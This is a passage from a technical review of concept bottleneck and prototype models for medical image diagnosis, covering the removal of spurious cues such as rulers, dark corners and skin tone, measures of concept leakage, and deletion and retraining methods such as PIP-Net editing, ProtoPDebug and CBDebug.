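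The air-pocket result is harder to interpret. Accuracy on melanomas rose only from 55.77% to 60%, and Yan and colleagues suggest that air pockets are not a significant cue. The errors fit this, because the original network did only moderately worse on melanomas than on benign lesions, whereas with dark corners it failed almost entirely on one class. But if air pockets hardly mattered, something else must explain the low accuracy before and after the edit. The images may have been harder to classify, or the network may have used an unidentified cue.

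Yan and colleagues also suggest that dark corners may be the main artefact limiting the accuracy of skin-cancer diagnosis. ConfDerm can't establish this, because each artefact perfectly predicted one class in its training data. In an ordinary collection, the links are weaker and several cues occur together, so the ConfDerm results don't show how much each artefact matters there.

After the edit, the printed explanation for melanoma listed clinical concepts and no longer included dark corners. For rulers and hair, the supplement states only that the model relies on them less. These changes in the explanation are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the penalty acts directly on the slopes that Yan and colleagues use as the explanation, so the model was trained to produce a better-looking one.

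The experiments also gave the method several advantages it would not have in a clinic. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and no practising clinician had to decide which concepts were irrelevant. Each subset had one known cue, and the rule named that cue. The gains were measured on test pictures in which the cue was arranged to mislead the model, and Yan and colleagues do not report how the edited models performed on ordinary ISIC pictures. The ConfDerm results therefore show that a rule can greatly reduce the harm from a strong, correctly identified cue, but not how often a clinic would benefit.

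### The same instruction, different ways to apply it

Yan and colleagues compared several ways of removing dark corners, varying both the edit and the part of the model that turns concept scores into a diagnosis. "Editing with normalisation", a method from earlier work on concept bottlenecks, sets the unwanted weight to zero and rescales the others. The L1 loss penalises absolute sizes, whereas the right-reasons loss penalises squares. The table shows accuracy over both classes.

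| Final part of the model | Editing with normalisation | L1 loss | Right-reasons loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear layer | 57.21% | 54.30% | 47.09% |
| Small two-layer network | not tested | 79.42% | 83.09% |
| Logic layer | 54.94% | 79.17% | 83.16% |

The right-reasons loss gave both the best result and the worst. On a linear layer it reduced accuracy to 47.09%, compared with 60.86% for the unedited network and 50% for guessing. The result was consistent, with a spread of only 0.39 points between runs. Yan and colleagues do not explain it. The other concept scores may also have carried information about dark corners, and the linear layer may have shifted its weight to them. That would also explain why accuracy fell below 50%, since a model that had only lost the cue should do no worse than chance.

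The logic layer was no more accurate than the small two-layer network, but it can print the rules it uses. Yan and colleagues report that normalised editing also reduced accuracy on benign lesions, the class that had no planted cue. The instruction to ignore dark corners was the same throughout, so a user cannot tell from the instruction alone whether the edit helped.

### The skin-tone experiment

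Yan and colleagues then treated dark skin as a concept to remove. Dermatologists often describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light) to type VI (deeply pigmented). Dermatology classifiers tend to do worse on dark skin, which is rare in most image collections. The training dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, had 7,755 pictures of light skin, 6,098 of intermediate skin and 2,168 of dark skin.

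Yan and colleagues retrained DeepDerm, an existing skin-disease classifier, on these pictures, with 22 clinical concepts and the concept "dark skin" from a dataset called SkinCon. They computed each concept's vector from 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. The dark-skin vector did not come from the heatmap search, which would be a poor way to find a property that covers most of the picture. The dark-skin vector was right on 80% of test pictures, compared with 100% for the artefact vectors in the earlier experiment.

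They tested the result on Diverse Dermatology Images, a separate collection of 656 pictures. The table gives AUCs.

| Skin type | Pictures | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Ignoring "dark skin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (light) | 208 | 64.13% ± 1.53 | 64.34% ± 1.93 | 65.32% ± 0.54 |
| III–IV (intermediate) | 241 | 68.43% ± 0.70 | 67.92% ± 0.73 | 68.77% ± 1.17 |
| V–VI (dark) | 207 | 57.93% ± 1.47 | 57.22% ± 2.13 | 60.03% ± 1.79 |
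| All | 656 | 63.36% ± 0.28 | 63.71% ± 0.34 | 64.57% ± 0.57 |

The largest gain was on dark skin, as hoped, but it was only 2.1 points, and the runs varied by nearly as much. With only 207 pictures, the AUC also has a standard error of about four points, even if half of them show cancer. Comparing two models on the same pictures reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The gap between light and dark skin shrank only from 6.2 points to 5.3, and an AUC of 60% is poor in absolute terms.

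### Is skin tone a spurious cue like a ruler?

The link between rulers and melanoma depends on when a clinic's staff choose to include a ruler in the photo, so it can reverse at another clinic. Attia and Mukherjee make a similar argument about skin tone, saying that the healthy skin around a lesion carries no diagnostic information. If a dataset happens to show one diagnosis more often on light skin, a network can learn that chance association.

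But skin tone is also related to the disease itself. *Demographics of malignant melanoma in Trinidad and Tobago* lists fair skin and ultraviolet light as the two biggest risk factors. The kind of melanoma differs too. Acral melanoma grows on the palms, soles and nail beds, and *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes* reports that it makes up 33–36% of melanomas in Black patients and 1% in non-Hispanic White patients. Its incidence is similar across groups, so its share is larger in Black patients mainly because other melanomas are much rarer in them.

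A model that lowers its estimate of melanoma risk for dark skin could therefore be right on average and still miss more of the melanomas in dark-skinned patients. Whether it should use skin tone this way depends partly on which errors matter most, a question that doesn't arise for rulers.

Skin tone also changes how other signs look. Redness, or erythema, often appears purple, brown or grey on dark skin, so a model may need to account for the surrounding tone to recognise it. *From What to How* (2025) found that a colour's location can matter too. It examined a melanoma classifier that treated a red or pink background as evidence against melanoma. Altering the redness lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. According to the same paper, red is a valid sign of melanoma when it belongs to the lesion, so telling a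 model to ignore red everywhere would remove both uses.

Forbidding the concept "dark skin" may not remove skin tone from the model, because labels for other concepts also vary with skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the clinical labels in SkinCon, the dataset that supplied Yan and colleagues' concepts. Among pictures of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked erythema were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. At that ratio, if they marked it in 60% of the light-skin pictures of a disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skin ones. For hyperpigmentation, the odds were 6.2 times as high on dark skin.

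Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels without giving it anyone's skin type. It reproduced the pattern on new pictures, with a ratio of 0.25 for erythema. Some of the difference in pigmentation may be real, because pigment changes after inflammation are more common in darker skin. Either way, the scores for "erythema" and "hyperpigmentation", both of which Yan and colleagues used, vary with skin tone, and a rule against using "dark skin" removes neither concept.

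Unequal performance may also have causes other than shortcut learning. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a dermatology model that worked better for some ages than others, encoded age, and predicted a label strongly correlated with age. The tests still found no clear pattern of shortcut learning. The disparity could have come from conditions that look different across groups, or from poorer labels or pictures. In such cases, removing the concept would not fix the disparity, and more examples from the affected group might help more.

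In a narrower intervention, Attia and Mukherjee used a classifier's own heatmaps to estimate where the lesion was, kept that area unchanged and repainted the surrounding skin in various realistic tones for training. Errors caused by changing the background fell nearly fourfold, with no loss of accuracy. The repainting breaks the link between the surrounding tone and the label without removing colour inside the lesion. But it doesn't show the network how a lesion looks on dark skin, because a lesion photographed on light skin keeps its original colours.

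### Later attempts

Work from 2026 has mostly extended single parts of Yan and colleagues' procedure. *S²COPE* (2026) comes closest to covering all of it, and it used a cue that occurs naturally in the data: coloured calibration patches, which tend to appear beside benign lesions in ISIC images. Its system generates its own concepts, and it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given any artefact names. The researchers used existing patch labels to choose which concepts to filter on, removed the training images that matched those concepts and retrained the final classifier.

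To test the correction, they pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly. The patches made the model wrong in 74.9% of cases before the correction and still did in 59.9% afterwards. One reason may be that the filter found only 83.4% of the pictures with patches, which left some of the link between patches and diagnoses in the training data. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports reducing a network's reliance on patches with only ten cleaned pictures, in which skin from elsewhere in the image covered the patch.

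Other researchers want to remove spurious cues without needing a person to name them. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one branch meant for disease features and another for artefacts, and penalised the branches for sharing information. On one standard dataset, average accuracy across the diagnostic classes was 80.5%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary ResNet50. But they used the usual test splits, where spurious cues still help, so the gain does not show that the model does not rely on them. Separating two sets of features also does not establish which set is medical, and Ross and colleagues had shown with coloured pictures that labels alone cannot determine this.

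In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for cues in models that take both pictures and text. They automatically built concept vectors for a vocabulary that included the 20,000 most common English words. In artificial tests where a cue's link with the label had reversed, their method identified the direction of the cue's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations. Their method failed for concepts about position, such as left and right, which heatmaps handle well. Using concept vectors and heatmaps together may therefore work best, particularly for cues like dark corners, which involve both appearance and position.

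Rahman and colleagues tested how reliably concept vectors identify the clinical features that a classifier uses. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known feature, such as an atypical pigment network. The training pictures with and without that feature were closely matched on six other features. A standard test based on concept vectors identified the right feature for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for all four classifiers built on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The test's concept rankings agreed only weakly between classifiers with the same design but different random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.32.

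## Does a named concept contain only what its name says?

A rule against using "ruler" applies to only one of the model's scores. Because of leakage, another score may also rise when a ruler is in the picture, so the ruler can still affect the diagnosis.

### A ruler inside the asymmetry score

Suppose a clinic has photographed 200 moles, all asymmetric. Half are melanomas. A ruler appears in 90 of the 100 melanoma pictures and in 10 of the 100 benign ones. A bottleneck model gives each picture two concept scores. The "ruler" score is 1 with a ruler and 0 without. The "asymmetry" score should be the same for every picture, but it is 0.9 with a ruler and 0.6 without. Both values are above 0.5, so the asymmetry concept's measured accuracy is 100%.

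The model adds 10 times the asymmetry score to 2 times the ruler score, subtracts 8, and predicts melanoma if the total is above zero. Removing "ruler" means setting its weight to zero.

| Picture | Asymmetry score | Total before removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 0.9 | 3 (95% melanoma) | 1 (73% melanoma) |
| Without a ruler | 0.6 | −2 (12% melanoma) | −2 (12% melanoma) |

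Removing the ruler concept makes the model less confident about pictures with rulers but changes none of its 200 predictions. Accuracy stays at 90%, and it would still drop to 10% at a clinic where the link between rulers and melanoma was reversed. The explanation looks better because it now lists only asymmetry, a real sign of melanoma.

### Defining and measuring leakage

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

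I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concept values, ĉ the model's scores and H the remaining uncertainty. Leakage is the extra information about the diagnosis that the scores give to someone who already knows the true concept values.

After the removal, asymmetry is the only concept in the example. Every mole is asymmetric, so knowing the true value leaves one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knowing the score reveals whether there is a ruler, which gives odds of nine to one and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits.

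With "ruler" still on the list, the same formula gives zero, because c then includes the ruler and the asymmetry score adds nothing to it. A model can therefore show no leakage over its whole list and still make a removal useless. Checking one concept at a time avoids this problem. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms:

- Inter-concept leakage: a concept's score carries more information about another concept than its true value does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).
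- Task leakage: a concept's score carries more information about the label than its true value does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

The asymmetry score carries one bit of information about the ruler and 0.53 bits about the diagnosis. True asymmetry carries none about either, because it is the same in every picture.

In real models these quantities have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their average losses. In tests on artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true amount, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which the true amount cannot be. The estimates are probably better for comparing models than for certifying that a model has no leakage.

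### Why training produces it

Most bottleneck models pass on even a yes-or-no concept as a number between 0 and 1, which can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model with "fur" and "tail", two concepts that cannot by themselves separate cats from dogs. If the model scores "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

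Whether training rewards such a code depends on how developers train the two halves of the model. Koh and colleagues tried three methods. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept detector. In joint training, both halves learn together to minimize the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

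The clinic example shows why joint training favours leakage. With "ruler" off the list, a model that scored every mole 0.9 for asymmetry would have an average concept loss of 0.11. Lowering the score to 0.6 for pictures without a ruler raises that loss to 0.31, but the ruler information lets the label loss fall from 0.69 to 0.33. At λ = 1, the leak therefore adds 0.20 to the weighted concept loss and reduces the label loss by 0.37. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that λ was only 0.01 for the bird models, and at that setting the leak would add 0.002.

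Leakage can improve label prediction because the concept set is incomplete, meaning that the picture X holds information about the label Y that the true concepts C lack, or I(Y; X | C) > 0. The missing information need not be medically relevant. A ruler predicts the label in the clinic's data, so a list without "ruler" is incomplete even if it contains every sign a dermatologist would want. Deleting a spurious concept and then retraining jointly can therefore reward the model for leaking that concept's information through the remaining ones.

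### The first demonstrations

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were useless for the task. They trained the concept detector first, without the odd-or-even labels, and then trained a label predictor on its scores. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

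They explain that a score depends on a picture's distance from the detector's decision boundary, so it also reflects general differences between pictures. Both scores correlated strongly with the main direction in which the digit pictures vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Another of their tests left out a concept that the label depended on. The label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, the label depends on the third number, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the true values of the two concepts allow an AUC of at most 87.5%. A jointly trained model reached 99.9%. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 75%. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not fix this, because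 the spare did not reliably learn the missing concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues found the same effect in knee x-rays. They trained models to predict arthritis severity from each of ten clinical concepts alone. Predictors given a concept's true value had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. Jointly trained models with one concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. Models trained independently or sequentially mostly had errors close to those of the predictors given true values, so joint training seems to have caused most of the leakage here, though the digit experiment shows that it isn't the only cause.

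### Which parts of the picture affect a score

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that heatmap methods may not suit these models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the pictures to test more directly which parts affect a concept's score. A concept's local region is the smallest part of the picture that is enough to show whether the concept is present, and a detector respects locality if changes elsewhere don't affect its score.

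They began with drawings of squares and triangles, in which the shape in one position was independent of the shape in another. Detectors of different depths all learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then searched outside the local region for the change that altered each score most. On average, the scores shifted by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in detectors with seven layers. Because the drawings contained no shortcut, this sensitivity cannot come from a spurious correlation in the data.

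Such a search produces patterns that no camera would record, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The seven-layer detector did well on a milder test, which covered shapes with a plain patch. Its score changed by 0.50 when the patch hid the relevant shape and by 0.05 when the patch hid another one.

In the patch test on bird photographs, hiding the relevant body part changed the score by 0.113, only slightly more than the 0.107 change from hiding an unrelated part. Covering the tail barely changed the score for tail colour, presumably because the detector inferred the colour from the head and body. Three newer designs were no better at distinguishing relevant regions from unrelated ones. The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where hiding the relevant region changed the score by 0.144 and hiding an unrelated one changed it by 0.095.

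Raman and colleagues link this problem to concepts that occur together. If most birds with a black head also have a black tail, a detector can get tail colour right without using the tail. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent among pictures with the same true value. In skin pictures, a detector for asymmetry could learn to detect rulers if clinics place them mostly beside asymmetric moles.

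Failing a locality test and leaking are separate faults. A tail-colour score inferred from the head may be correct and contain nothing extra, yet it fails the locality test. An asymmetry score that also varies with the lesion's colour leaks, but it would pass the test because the colour is inside the local region. The patch test is still useful when removing a ruler as a cue, because if covering the ruler changes the asymmetry score, the removal is probably incomplete.

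### Did the design ever contain a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from the design. All information passes through the concept scores, and training requires each score to predict its concept, but nothing requires a score to contain only that concept. A score could even encode the entire picture and still satisfy the training objective.

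To measure what the learned concepts contained, they withheld some properties from the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about each withheld property was removed by the model's internal scores, beyond what the true concepts removed. For birds, the figure was 3.8% for both the concept bottleneck and an ordinary network with no concept training. In a dataset of simple rendered objects, the bottleneck retained 20.6% of the information about orientation, which was irrelevant to the label. Leakage can therefore occur even when the leaked information doesn't help predict the label.

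Their remedy adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information a score Zⱼ holds about the picture beyond the true concept. In practice, the penalty pulls the score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the clinic example, 0.6 and 0.9 would both have to become the same number. The table compares ordinary bottlenecks with those trained under the strongest penalty.

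| Dataset | Leaked share, ordinary | Leaked share, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

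The results for simple objects support the argument well. The concepts there predicted the label only weakly, and the ordinary models were almost perfect only because of leaked information. The evidence from photographs is weaker. The leaked share was small for birds and animals, though an average over many properties could hide one large leak. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed hardly any of the leaked information.

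Another remedy is to give the label predictor only yes-or-no concepts. Havasi and colleagues train it on the true values. For a new picture, their model repeatedly draws each concept as present or absent, with the score as the probability, and averages the resulting predictions. The label predictor therefore never learns to use the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 to detect a ruler. But if a ruler raises a mole's asymmetry score from 0.6 to 0.9, the mole still counts as asymmetric in more of the draws, which can shift the average. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about digit pictures.

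Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that limiting leakage can raise accuracy, as it did from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained bird model. Their training objective penalises the total information that the concept scores hold about the picture, but still rewards predicting the label. A spurious cue that helps predict the label, such as a ruler in the picture, therefore remains worth encoding, and the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the scores no longer contain such cues.

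### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept models leak and objects to treating all leakage as a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The proposal is to allow leakage that leaves the model accurate and lets people correct its concepts. It divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Leakage is then benign under two conditions:

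- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold all the information about the label that the picture contains and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept adds to the prediction sits in the part that a correction changes, with no copy elsewhere.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label loss after replacing every concept with its true value. In a bird task with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a model trained this way could also leak information through 500 unlabelled numbers. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and detected the concepts about equally well. For each species, the two models shared on average 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained bottlenecks with different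 random starts.

This is good evidence that leakage need not damage accuracy or concept detection. The weight comparison is weaker evidence about the model's reasons. It leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the 26-point advantage must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. A user who read the five main concepts for a species would see nearly the same list for both models.

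The support for localisation is also indirect. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that the training term produces sufficiency, but the proof assumes localisation. The argument for localisation is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and storing a concept once is simpler than storing it twice. One experiment trained a network with no concept labels in its loss, but overwrote 22 neurons with true concept values during training. Those neurons later predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. This shows that the neurons contain the concepts, but not that the rest of the network lacks them.

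The two conditions conflict when the goal is to remove spurious cues, and an editor needs localisation. In the clinic example with "ruler" on the list, the true ruler value adds 0.53 bits to asymmetry. But the asymmetry score already reveals the ruler, so the ruler score adds nothing to it. The model therefore fails the localisation condition, and setting the ruler's weight to zero doesn't remove the cue. If the condition held, doing so would remove those 0.53 bits.

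Sufficiency, by contrast, can require a model to keep a shortcut. The remainders must keep everything that predicts the label in the data. A ruler that is not among the named concepts predicts the label, so a model that ignored it would violate the condition. The same applies to any unnamed difference between cameras or clinics that predicts the label. Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about such shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general, so calling leakage "benign" does not mean that the model is right for the right reasons. Even the assurance about corrections is limited. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that the two conditions do not rule out harmful corrections.

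*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that task leakage can be useful if developers control it, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. This suits someone editing concepts better, because removing a named cue fails if other concepts leak the same information. But it still allows a cue that nobody has named to affect the predicted label.

### What the edit leaves behind

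In models that compute scores from concept activation vectors, such as Yan and colleagues' skin classifier, this kind of leakage occurs whenever adding one concept to an image shifts the network's features in a direction that isn't at right angles to another concept's vector. Suppose the vector for rulers is (3, 4), the vector for asymmetry is (4, 0), and adding a ruler to a photograph shifts the features by (0.6, 0.8). The ruler score rises by (1.8 + 3.2) / 25 = 0.2, but the asymmetry score also rises, by 2.4 / 16 = 0.15, although the mole is the same. A rule against using "ruler" affects only the ruler score, so the model still counts the extra 0.15 as evidence of asymmetry.

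## Is it enough to delete the unwanted concept?

The simplest way to remove a concept is to set its weight to zero. The edit takes seconds and needs no training data, so a hospital could make it on a model it bought. Leakage is a reason to expect problems, but the first experiments were encouraging.

### Setting a weight to zero

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) added a concept bottleneck to networks that others had already trained. They computed concept scores from concept activation vectors, using the formula that Yan and colleagues later applied to skin images, and fitted a single layer of weights to predict the classes from the scores.

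One experiment tested edits on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by what else appears in them. The model had to distinguish five classes, and the surroundings of one class differed between training and test. In one scenario, for example, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, while the test pictures of tables showed a cat instead.

The first edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. This lowers the score for "table" in every picture with a dog, so a second edit also scaled up the other positive weights for that class to restore the old total. If "table" had weights of 3 on "dog", 2 on "wood" and 1 on "chair", deleting "dog" would leave a total of 3, and rescaling would double the other two weights to 4 and 2. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on pictures from the test setting, which a user would not normally have.

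The table shows average accuracy over ten scenarios, with standard errors. The second model adds a side channel that bypasses the concepts, to recover accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

| Model | Unedited | Weight set to zero | Zero and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 65.6% ± 2.5 | 68.6% ± 2.6 | 75.0% ± 1.9 | 85.9% ± 2.8 |
| With side channel | 65.7% ± 3.9 | 67.2% ± 3.3 | 71.3% ± 2.7 | 86.1% ± 3.2 |

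Deletion alone added only three points. In the bottleneck-only model, it helped in five scenarios, changed nothing in two and hurt in three. Rescaling raised the gain to almost half that of fine-tuning. The gains were smaller with the side channel, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest still held information about the deleted concept.

Rescaling may have helped for another reason, since larger weights make the model more likely to answer "table" whether or not the dog ever mattered. The accuracies for single scenarios are consistent with test sets of 36 to 50 pictures, so they appear to cover only the class whose surroundings changed. If so, they would not show any other objects that the model now mistakes for tables. When Yan and colleagues used the same rescaling to remove dark corners from a skin classifier, accuracy fell.

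In these tests the researchers knew which cue to delete. They then asked 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning to edit models in nine scenarios without being told the cue. Each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without seeing the effect on accuracy. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

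The volunteers' edits raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. A program that used the test pictures to pick the best deletions reached 74.0%. Every volunteer improved accuracy on average across the nine scenarios, but only eight of the 30 improved it in every scenario. The side channel made little difference this time, as the gain was 9.4 points with it and 9.9 without it.

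The edits only slightly reduced accuracy on the other classes. In the scenario where every keyboard in training came with a cat, accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.8% in the model with the side channel. With five equally large classes, that gain alone would raise overall accuracy by about 5.4 points. Overall accuracy rose by 4.7 points, from 76.4% to 81.1%, so the other four classes lost slightly less than one point each on average.

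### Deleting visual patterns

The MetaShift results measure how well a model recognises a class when the cue that usually appears with it is missing. A cue can also appear with the wrong class, which is more dangerous in medicine if the cue suggests that a cancer is harmless. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) tested deleting the unwanted concept in that case.

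PIP-Net learns its own unnamed concepts from the pictures. Each one is a prototype, a recurring visual pattern that a person can inspect as a row of image patches. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares the model to a scoring sheet. PIP-Net finds each prototype's strongest match anywhere in the picture, multiplies the strength of that match by a non-negative weight, and adds up the points for each class. If it finds no relevant prototype, every class scores zero and the model abstains.

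Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on ISIC pictures in which half the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had coloured calibration patches beside them. They used existing outlines of the patches to find 43 prototypes that responded to the patches, then set those prototypes' weights to zero. They also pasted coloured patches into the malignant test pictures. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

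| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without patches | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Of the 361 malignant pictures with pasted patches, the model got 33 right before the edit and 237 afterwards. Pasting in a patch reduced its accuracy by 58 points before the edit and by fewer than four afterwards. This is strong evidence that deletion can work without retraining. The correction in *S²COPE*, on a different model, was far less effective against pasted patches.

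Deletion worked here because the model had other evidence to use. In benign pictures with coloured calibration patches, the average number of prototypes it found dropped from 13.6 to 2.6, but the remaining ones were enough. The patches were also an easy cue to delete, since they look nothing like skin and lie away from the lesion. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows that some PIP-Net prototypes mix several concepts, and deleting one of those could remove useful evidence along with the cue.

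A second test, on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, went less well. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a type of view that emergency staff take when a patient cannot move. These patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture. When Nauta and colleagues deleted those 20 prototypes, the model abstained on about half the X-rays with that view, giving every class a score of zero. Abstaining is safer than guessing from the view, but it leaves doctors without help for the patients most likely to have a fracture.

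### Two ways deletion fails

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) distinguishes two ways deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may still carry the cue, as when an asymmetry score rises if a ruler is present. Or the model may have relied on the cue so heavily that too little useful evidence remains, as with the hip X-rays.

The second failure can occur without any leakage. Suppose a model adds 4 points for a ruler and 1 for asymmetry, always subtracts 2, and predicts melanoma if the total is above zero. If we set the ruler's weight to zero, an asymmetric mole scores −1 and any other mole −2, so the model classifies every mole as benign. Asymmetry may be a good sign of melanoma, but its weight is too small to offset the 2 points subtracted.

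Training the model again after the deletion is a fragile remedy, as Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) explain in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, a study of an earlier type of prototype model called ProtoPNets. If the whole network is retrained on the same data, another prototype can learn the deleted cue. If only the final weights are retrained, the model has to use the remaining prototypes, which may be poor because it didn't need good ones while it had the cue.

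Their method, ProtoPDebug, keeps a record of what people have rejected. A person looks at where each prototype responds in the training pictures it matches best. When the person marks a response as irrelevant, the program cuts out that part of the picture and adds it to a forbidden set. Further training then includes a forgetting loss:

(1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f)

Here v is the number of classes, p is any prototype of class y, f is any cut-out forbidden for that class, and act(p, f) is how strongly the two match. The loss penalises the strongest forbidden match in each class. A second term, the remembering loss, rewards matches with cut-outs that the person approved. Unlike a pixel mask, a rejected cut-out applies to every picture.

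In a first test, Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares in the training pictures of three of five bird species. ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on pictures without squares when given one rejected example per square. A competing method, which penalises prototypes for responding to masked pixels, did not match that network even with a mask for every training picture.

They then used birds in natural surroundings and recruited ten laypeople for each round of feedback to judge whether a patch showed part of the bird or only background. Participants took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. After the first correction, the model mostly avoided the rejected branches and sky, but for one species it started using the sea. The participants rejected that too, and the next model passed. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. On chest X-rays, where the researchers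 gave the feedback themselves, F1 for detecting COVID-19 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

The switch to the sea is a problem for any edit made once and never checked. People had not rejected the sea in the first round, because the model was not yet using it.

### Changing what the data reward

Retraining on unchanged data rewards a model for using the ruler again. Enouen and Galhotra therefore change the training data so that the unwanted concept no longer predicts the label. Their method, CBDebug, has four steps, which begin after a person has deleted the unwanted concepts.

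To rebalance the data, the program first needs to know which pictures contain the cue, and nobody has labelled them. It runs the model's own concept detector over the training set and records each picture's scores for the deleted concepts, so a single decision to delete "ruler" is enough to give every picture a ruler score.

The second step, permutation weighting, decides how much each picture should count. The program makes a copy of the list of ruler scores and diagnoses, then shuffles the diagnoses in the copy, which breaks any link between the two. It trains a small classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled list, the picture's weight is

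u = η / (1 − η)

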